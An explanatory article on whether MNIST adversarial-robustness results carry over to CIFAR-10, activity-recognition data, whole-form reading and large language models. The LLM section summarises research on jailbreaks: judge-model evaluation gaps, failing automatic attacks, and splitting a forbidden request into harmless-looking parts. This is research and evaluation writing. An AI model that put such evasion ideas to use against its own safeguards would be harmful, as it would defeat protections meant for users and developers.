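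In *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues applied the measure to MNIST with Θ at 80%. They used the first 1,000 test images, all written by students. The network scored 100% for noise and for shifts, 66% for zoom, 4.6% for compression and 0.1% for blur and brightness. The shifts range only from −1 to 1, apparently in pixels, so the 100% doesn't contradict Mu and Gilmer's result. The 0.1% for brightness is harder to believe. Only one of 1,024 brightness levels passed, so a change too small to see would have pushed accuracy below 80%, whereas Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network kept 97% accuracy under a visible change. The program that altered the images may be at fault.

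Testing 1,024 levels of noise took 27 hours. The researchers cut this to 54 minutes by testing more levels only where accuracy might cross 80%. Their method assumes a limit on how sharply the accuracy curve can bend, and under that assumption it also bounds the error in the score.

The security counterargument is that attackers don't choose changes by how often they occur. An attacker who finds one damaging change, however rare, can use it every time. The Boundary Attack on MNIST showed that an attacker also doesn't need to know a network's internals. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls robustness to "adversarial exploitation" fundamentally important in safety-critical uses, but it also has a chapter on balancing average and worst-case performance.

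Arcaini and colleagues accept part of this reply. They present their tests as a complement to attacks, concede that adversarial examples can still occur, and measure their network's vulnerability to them separately. Which tests a system needs depends on whether anyone gains from a wrong answer. A program that sorts old census forms mainly has to cope with smudges and crooked scans. A cheque reader also faces fraud, so it needs both kinds of test, because a network can do well on one and badly on the other. The PGD-trained network in Mu and Gilmer's study withstands small deliberate changes far better than an ordinary one, yet it misreads more than half of the digits when the background darkens.

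## Comparisons with larger benchmarks and with recordings from daily life

Researchers test whether an MNIST result holds for harder images by repeating the experiment on photographs, most often from CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Many effects go in the same direction on both datasets but differ in size, and a few go in opposite directions.

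### How far away the errors lie

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions with different labels, and an adversarial example lies just across a boundary between two regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far test images lie from these boundaries in many directions.

For each image x, their program looks for the smallest change that fools the network, then for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and so on. Each time it minimises

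1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖,

where L is the network's loss, so the first term shrinks as the answer gets worse, and κ sets how much the size of the change counts. The network must get x + δ wrong, every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and δ must be perpendicular to all the changes found before. This last condition ensures that no direction is merely a mixture of the others.

The researchers ran the program on 100 photographs and 500 digits. It found 50 directions, the planned limit, for every photograph, but fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the digits. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks when an attacker can use only one of these directions. The L2 size of the change is 2 for the digits and 0.25 for the photographs, which makes the first direction about equally harmful on both.

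| Direction the attacker uses | MNIST, change of 2 | CIFAR-10, change of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1.77% | 1.91% |
| Second | 18.34% | 4.76% |
| Third | 47.91% | 5.72% |
| Fifth | 83.54% | 7.62% |
| Tenth | 93.55% | 10.48% |

Changing a photograph along the tenth direction is nearly as harmful as changing it along the first. On digits, a change along the fifth direction already leaves most answers the same, even though its L2 size is 2, eight times the 0.25 used on photographs. The difference per value is larger still, because a photograph contains more values than a digit. Spread evenly, these changes move each pixel of a digit by 0.071 and each value in a photograph by 0.0045, about a sixteenth as much.

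Some of the difference may come from the search, which had more trouble with MNIST and could have missed directions there. We also don't know how many directions a photograph has beyond the fiftieth.

Paiton and colleagues then mixed the directions at random and followed each mixture until the label changed. With an ordinary network and photographs, at least 40% of the mixtures reached a boundary while all pixel values were still between 0 and 1. With digits and the first six directions, only about 10% did. The others reached a boundary only where some pixel values were below 0 (black) or above 1 (white), which is impossible in a real image.

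MNIST's pixel values probably explain much of this. Most of them are at one end of the range, so a white pixel can get darker but not lighter. If darkening a patch of white background fools the network, the opposite change isn't possible. A random mixture of the six directions uses each one forwards or backwards with equal chance, so only one mixture in 64 uses all six forwards. Most pixel values in a photograph lie in the middle of the range and can move either way.

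MNIST is therefore unusual as well as easy. This weakens the argument that a method which fails on MNIST will fail everywhere, because it holds only if MNIST is easier in every respect that matters. MNIST is harder to attack, since there are fewer harmful directions and each requires a larger change. A new attack that does badly on digits could still work well on photographs. The argument is more reliable for defences, though a defence designed to block many harmful directions at once might show little benefit on MNIST because there are few to block.

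Other findings on MNIST carried over to CIFAR-10. On both datasets, adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the images. The adversarially trained MNIST network kept 68.99% accuracy at a change of 2, and the CIFAR-10 one kept 65.4% at a change of 0.5. Paiton and colleagues describe the results on the two datasets as largely consistent, apart from such differences in size. They also found that the boundaries of adversarially trained networks were more curved on MNIST along the harmful directions.

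The study uses MNIST as a proxy for CIFAR-10 in one place. The researchers trained each type of digit network from five random starting points and got similar distances every time, so they used only one network of each type for CIFAR-10. This saved a lot of computing, but nobody checked whether networks trained on CIFAR-10's photographs vary as little.

Researchers often use different networks for different datasets, and the choice of network could also affect robustness. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) controls for this by training the same three network designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The MNIST versions were more robust at every stage of training examined, except that after the first pass through the data, the largest design, ResNet50, was about equally robust on both. The data or the task must therefore account for part of the difference in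 robustness.

### Detectors of attacked images

Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, including one that relied on MNIST's white borders. Their results for three other methods show how much a comparison can depend on the dataset.

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had added an eleventh label, "adversarial", and trained the network to use it for attacked images. A second method, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to training images of the same label. If h(x) stands for the output of the last hidden layer, the score is the average of

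exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

over all training images s with that label, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. A low score means that the image resembles few of the training images, so the detector rejects it. This technique is called kernel density estimation.

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network. The detector runs the same image many times with different units off and measures how much the answers vary:

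U(x) = (average of ‖F(x)‖²) − ‖average of F(x)‖²,

where F(x) is the list of label probabilities from one run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. If half the runs are certain of one label and half of another, U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The detector rejects images for which U is high.

Carlini and Wagner first used their standard attack, which ignores the detector, and then wrote attacks that took each detector into account. Without a detector, the average L2 change needed on MNIST was 2.05.

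| Detector | Detection of the standard attack, MNIST | Detection of the standard attack, CIFAR-10 | Change needed to evade it, MNIST | Change needed to evade it, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra label | 98.5% | 70%, with 40% false alarms | 2.26 | less than 5% larger |
| Kernel density | works | fails | 3.81 | no increase |
| Dropout | 75% | 95% | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times larger |

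On MNIST, kernel density estimation performed slightly better than dropout. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the attacked photographs scored higher than the originals. Dropout was by far the best of the three detectors on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results would have led a researcher to pick the wrong one.

Carlini and Wagner suggest that the kernel density detector works on digits because it is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier. Earlier work had found that a closely related classifier resists attacks on MNIST. Defences that other researchers had tested only on MNIST typically did badly on CIFAR-10. Some could not classify the photographs accurately, some failed to detect even the one-step attack FGSM, and others were easier to defeat there than the other defences in the study. Most defences that forced attackers to make larger changes on MNIST had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10.

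Dropout is the exception, since it multiplied the smallest harmful change by 1.8 on MNIST and by about 5 on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested it only on digits would have underrated it. But the fivefold increase didn't help much, because the original change was tiny. A change of 1.1 was still invisible on photographs, while changes of nearly 4 on digits were becoming noticeable.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) retested published defences and skipped MNIST whenever a defence was also claimed to work on a larger dataset. This is a sensible way to look for failures, since one failure is enough to refute a broad claim, but it doesn't show whether the defence's MNIST result was correct.

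### Robust accuracy on photographs

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 still had 88.00% accuracy after years of attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network from the same research at only 44.04%, although attacks on it could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03.

Over the next seven years, the best CIFAR-10 figure rose to 73.71%, still below the 2017 figure for MNIST. The leading network, from 2024, used 300 million synthetic images in training, or 5,000 for every photograph in the dataset. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%.

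Percentages for different datasets are not directly comparable because the budgets differ. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust networks lose, reports that RobustBench allows changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but only 4/255 on ImageNet. A defence could therefore score higher on ImageNet even if it withstands only smaller changes there.

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images much less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network from 99.2% to 98.8%. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 87.14% for their network and 94.78% for a normally trained one, a loss of more than seven percentage points, though the two networks differ somewhat in size. The current leader has recovered most of that loss, with 93.68%, but it is a much larger network trained on far more images.

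The gap is similar for proven accuracy. On MNIST, researchers have proved that a network correctly classifies 87% of the test images under changes of up to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, a 2020 network listed in RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% under changes of up to 8/255, and it correctly classifies only 44.73% of unaltered photographs.

Adversarial training worked on photographs as well as digits, and the leading networks still use it. Many other ideas failed when tested. Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 list have robust accuracies below 2%, although their ordinary accuracies are around 90%. These failures happened on photographs, so replacing MNIST with a harder dataset doesn't by itself prevent bad evaluations.

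Rankings of defences seem to carry over better than scores, at least between similar datasets. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that three defences rank 5th, 9th and 43rd on the CIFAR-10 list and 1st, 4th and 17th on the CIFAR-100 list, so their order is the same. But three defences are a small sample, one of them used networks of different sizes on the two datasets, and both datasets contain small colour photographs in the same format. The agreement gives us no reason to expect the same order on digits.

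MeanSparse, which is added to trained networks, allows a closer comparison. It removes small variations around the average of a network's internal features, much as a threshold removes small changes to MNIST's pixels. RobustBench lists three networks with and without MeanSparse. The table shows their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the strongest known attack on each network.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, strongest attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest attack |
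| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 1st | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ranked 4th | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ranked 1st | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to help in all three cases under AutoAttack. But when the stronger attack uses a smooth approximation of the removal step to compute the gradient, each network is slightly less robust than it was without MeanSparse. This pattern holds on both datasets. Rounding the pixels of a digit may also only appear to improve robustness.

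Small differences between papers can also come from shortcuts in testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out one of AutoAttack's attacks and uses a quarter of the test images. It reports accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the official ones, which is close to the 0.61-point gap between the first and second networks on the CIFAR-10 list.

### Small problems and large language models

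Much research on attacks has moved from image classifiers to large language models. Researchers disagree about whether studying problems such as small changes to an image of a digit can still contribute to this work.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field needs more problems of this kind. The team includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had both shown how misleading MNIST results can be. They call robustness to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, and consider attacks on language models harder to define, solve and measure. They write that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, "we have little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges".

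Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reached a similar view independently. They write the robustness of a model f at an input x as

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where C(x) contains the altered inputs that the attacker may use and d measures how much the output changes. For a digit classifier, C(x) is the set of images within the budget, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

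All three parts of this definition cause trouble for language models:

- The allowed set C(x) has no natural limit. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce text its developers forbid, may be of any length and need not resemble any other prompt.
- Nobody has an agreed measure d of harmful output. Researchers often ask another language model to judge, and Rando and colleagues point out that a defence with a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective against prompts that the judge gets wrong.
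- The maximum is hard to find because text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it in tiny steps along a gradient. In 2025, people still found better jailbreaks than automatic searches did.

Researchers can check an attack on a digit classifier by letting it change the image without limit. The attack must then succeed, since it can replace the image with a grey square or another digit, so a failure shows that the attack is broken. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for language models, because even unlimited automatic attacks often failed against models without special defences. A failed attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on MNIST.

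Rando and colleagues also set out the opposing views. The field may look less successful because it now works on real security problems. Researchers knew that small pixel changes were a simplification, and they could define similar limits for text, such as prefixes of a fixed length, but they have mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. Jailbreaks might be easier to stop in one respect, because a language model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must apply the label "guacamole" to images of guacamole but not to images of cats. Supporters of current methods add that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, and that several layers of protection may reduce the risk enough.

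Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, which makes "never" hard to define. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better but see little improvement against the worst ones. They also worry that outsiders can't properly test protections that are layered and secret. They think attacks on real products are valuable when the possible harm is clear, and that researchers who want to understand why attacks work should choose problems they can state exactly.

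The history of MNIST partly supports this position. Because the perturbation budget and the test images were fixed, outsiders could prove that a published defence didn't work. But a well-defined problem did not ensure that researchers tested their own defences properly. Schwinn and colleagues note that standard attacks later broke many of the defences, even though those attacks already existed when the defences were published. They blame a narrow focus on improving scores. For language models, they recommend open models, shared rankings and separate tests for each type of harm.

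Neither paper shows that a defence's success on digits or photographs predicts its success on a language model. The lessons that do carry over are to test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, to check whether the attack improves with more computing time, and to distrust a defence that depends on secrecy. Researchers could have learned all three from any small, fixed problem.

### Phones, pockets and ordinary days

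The UCI-HAR volunteers all wore the same model of phone at the waist and followed the same programme. A harder test would use data from a different phone, a different way of carrying it, or a day outside the laboratory.

Phones differ in how regularly they record. For *UniMiB SHAR*, Micucci, Mobilio and Napoletano (2016) collected acceleration data from 30 people with a Samsung Galaxy Nexus. They found that Android doesn't guarantee the requested number of readings per second and that the rate usually fluctuates during a recording, so they resampled the data to a steady 50 readings per second.

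A product that skips this step misjudges time. If a phone delivers only 45 readings per second and the program assumes 50, a movement that repeats f times a second appears to repeat

f × 50/45

times. Someone walking at 2 steps a second seems to take 2.2, and a window of 128 readings covers 2.84 seconds instead of 2.56. Many of UCI-HAR's 561 features measure the energy in particular frequency bands, and some of that energy would move to the wrong band. No budget for small, separate changes to the features describes this error, because a single cause changes many features together.

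Where people carry the phone also matters. Micucci and colleagues' volunteers kept it in a front trouser pocket, half the time on the left and half on the right. A phone there turns with the thigh, so it lies roughly flat when the person sits and upright when they stand. This might well make sitting and standing easier to tell apart than with a phone at the waist, where classifiers trained on UCI-HAR confuse them most. A change of position can therefore make a task easier for a classifier trained on the new position while making one trained on the old position much less accurate.

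*Towards Robust and Deployable Gesture and Activity Recognisers* (Kunwar, 2021) cites earlier smartwatch research which found that even taking a watch off and putting it back on can lower accuracy. Kunwar treats robustness as a matter of differences between people and between situations, and tests for both by leaving out one user at a time and, separately, one situation at a time. In each case, the classifier trains on the remaining recordings and is tested on those left out.

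UCI-HAR's official split tests models on new people, but not in new situations. Every volunteer did the programme twice, once with the phone on the left of the belt and once with it placed as they liked. Researchers who can tell the two sessions apart could therefore run a limited version of Kunwar's second test by training on the first session and testing on the second. This would still not cover phones in pockets or bags, or watches.

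The range of people is narrow too. Micucci and colleagues compared the smartphone datasets released between 2012 and 2016 and found that they averaged 18 people each. In the datasets that report ages, including their own, nobody was older than 62, and UCI-HAR's oldest volunteer was 48. Yet one reason to recognise activities is to detect falls, and about 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year. UCI-HAR also doesn't give its volunteers' sex, height or weight, so nobody can check whether a classifier does worse for heavier or shorter people.

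Micucci and colleagues found lower accuracy on their own dataset for people whose recordings were not in the training data, as other researchers have found on UCI-HAR and KU-HAR. Pebrianto compared those two datasets using networks trained separately on each. The comparison shows that splitting by person lowers measured accuracy on both, but it does not show how well a network trained on UCI-HAR would do on KU-HAR's recordings.

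Such a transfer test is hard to arrange because datasets rarely have the same labels. UniMiB SHAR contains nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall, but only walking, going upstairs and going downstairs match UCI-HAR's labels. Testing only these three would leave out most of what makes UniMiB SHAR different, while testing everything would guarantee many errors, because a UCI-HAR classifier would have to give running, jumping, standing up and every other unmatched activity one of its six labels.

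A classifier in daily use regularly receives data from movements outside its classes, since people cycle, cook and drop their phones. Kunwar's recognisers, which detect paying with a watch and steering a car, have an extra "rejection" class for movements that are neither. UCI-HAR has no such class, so an experiment on it can't measure how often a classifier would mistake a movement outside its classes, such as cycling, for walking.

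The proportions of activities also change outside the laboratory. UCI-HAR's volunteers spent similar amounts of time in each posture, but many people sit for much longer than they stand. In the creators' test, the classifier labelled 57 of the 491 sitting windows, or 11.6%, as standing. If someone sits for nine hours and stands for three, the classifier would label about one hour of sitting as standing at the same error rate. Even if it labels all the real standing correctly, it would report about four hours of standing, a third too much, although its accuracy for each posture hasn't changed.

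Recordings from ordinary days, such as those in Capture-24 and ExtraSensory, come closer to these conditions. Their labels are less reliable because no researcher films the participants. Capture-24's labels come largely from photographs taken by a camera each participant wore, and ExtraSensory's come from participants' own reports. When a classifier's prediction differs from such a label, the label may be wrong, so a low score on these datasets is harder to interpret than one on UCI-HAR.

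### From single digits to whole forms

A machine that reads cheques or forms has to find the right field in an image of the whole page, separate the digits, read each one and decide whether to accept the result. MNIST tests only the reading step, on digits that are already found, separated, scaled and centred.

A small error rate per digit also adds up over a long number. If a classifier reads each digit correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it reads all n digits correctly with probability pⁿ. The LeNet-5 network that Yadav and Bottou tested misreads 0.82% of the official MNIST test digits, so it would get 6.4% of eight-digit account numbers wrong. Their committee of three networks, with an error rate of 0.24%, would still get 1.9% wrong. The true shares might be somewhat lower, because odd handwriting can cause several errors in the same number.

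Separation can cause errors that look like poor reading. MNIST's creators centred each digit by its ink. Suppose a program cuts out a digit together with a stray piece of its neighbour, which has a fifth as much ink and lies 12 pixels away. The centre of the ink then moves by

12 × 0.2/1.2 = 2 pixels,

and the digit ends up off centre by that amount. The program also has to shrink the digit to fit both pieces into the usual box. Classifiers trained on centred digits cope badly with such shifts: moving the test digits by three pixels left one of them with an accuracy of about 60%. Training on shifted digits would help, but an experiment on the standard MNIST images gives no reason to do it.

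Whole forms also contain information that single digits lack. A cheque gives the amount in words as well as figures, and a postal code must match the town in the address. A program that compares the two can catch some misread digits, including some that an attacker has altered. A digit classifier's robust error may therefore be higher or lower than that of the product that contains it.

Finally, a product can refuse to answer and pass the image to a clerk. If a clerk costs 5 cents per item and a misread item costs 5 dollars on average, the machine should refuse whenever it estimates the chance of an error at more than 1%:

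chance of an error > cost of a clerk / cost of an error.

The rule works only if the estimates are accurate, including for blots, letters and crossed-out figures. MNIST does not deliberately include any of these, and all its images are labelled as digits. Schott and colleagues made unrecognisable images that a network trained to resist attacks classified as digits with at least 90% confidence, so high confidence alone is not a reliable sign that an image shows a digit.

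A filter that works well on single digits can also reject many multi-digit numbers. The one that Liu and colleagues tested on MNIST removed 75% of ordinary mistakes and only 3% of correctly read digits. If it did equally well with a classifier that misreads 1% of digits, it would reject 3.7% of all digits and cut the error rate among the rest to about 0.26%. But one rejected digit is enough to send an account number to the clerk. With eight digits and independent rejections, that would happen to about 26% of account numbers, and about 2% of the accepted numbers would still be wrong.
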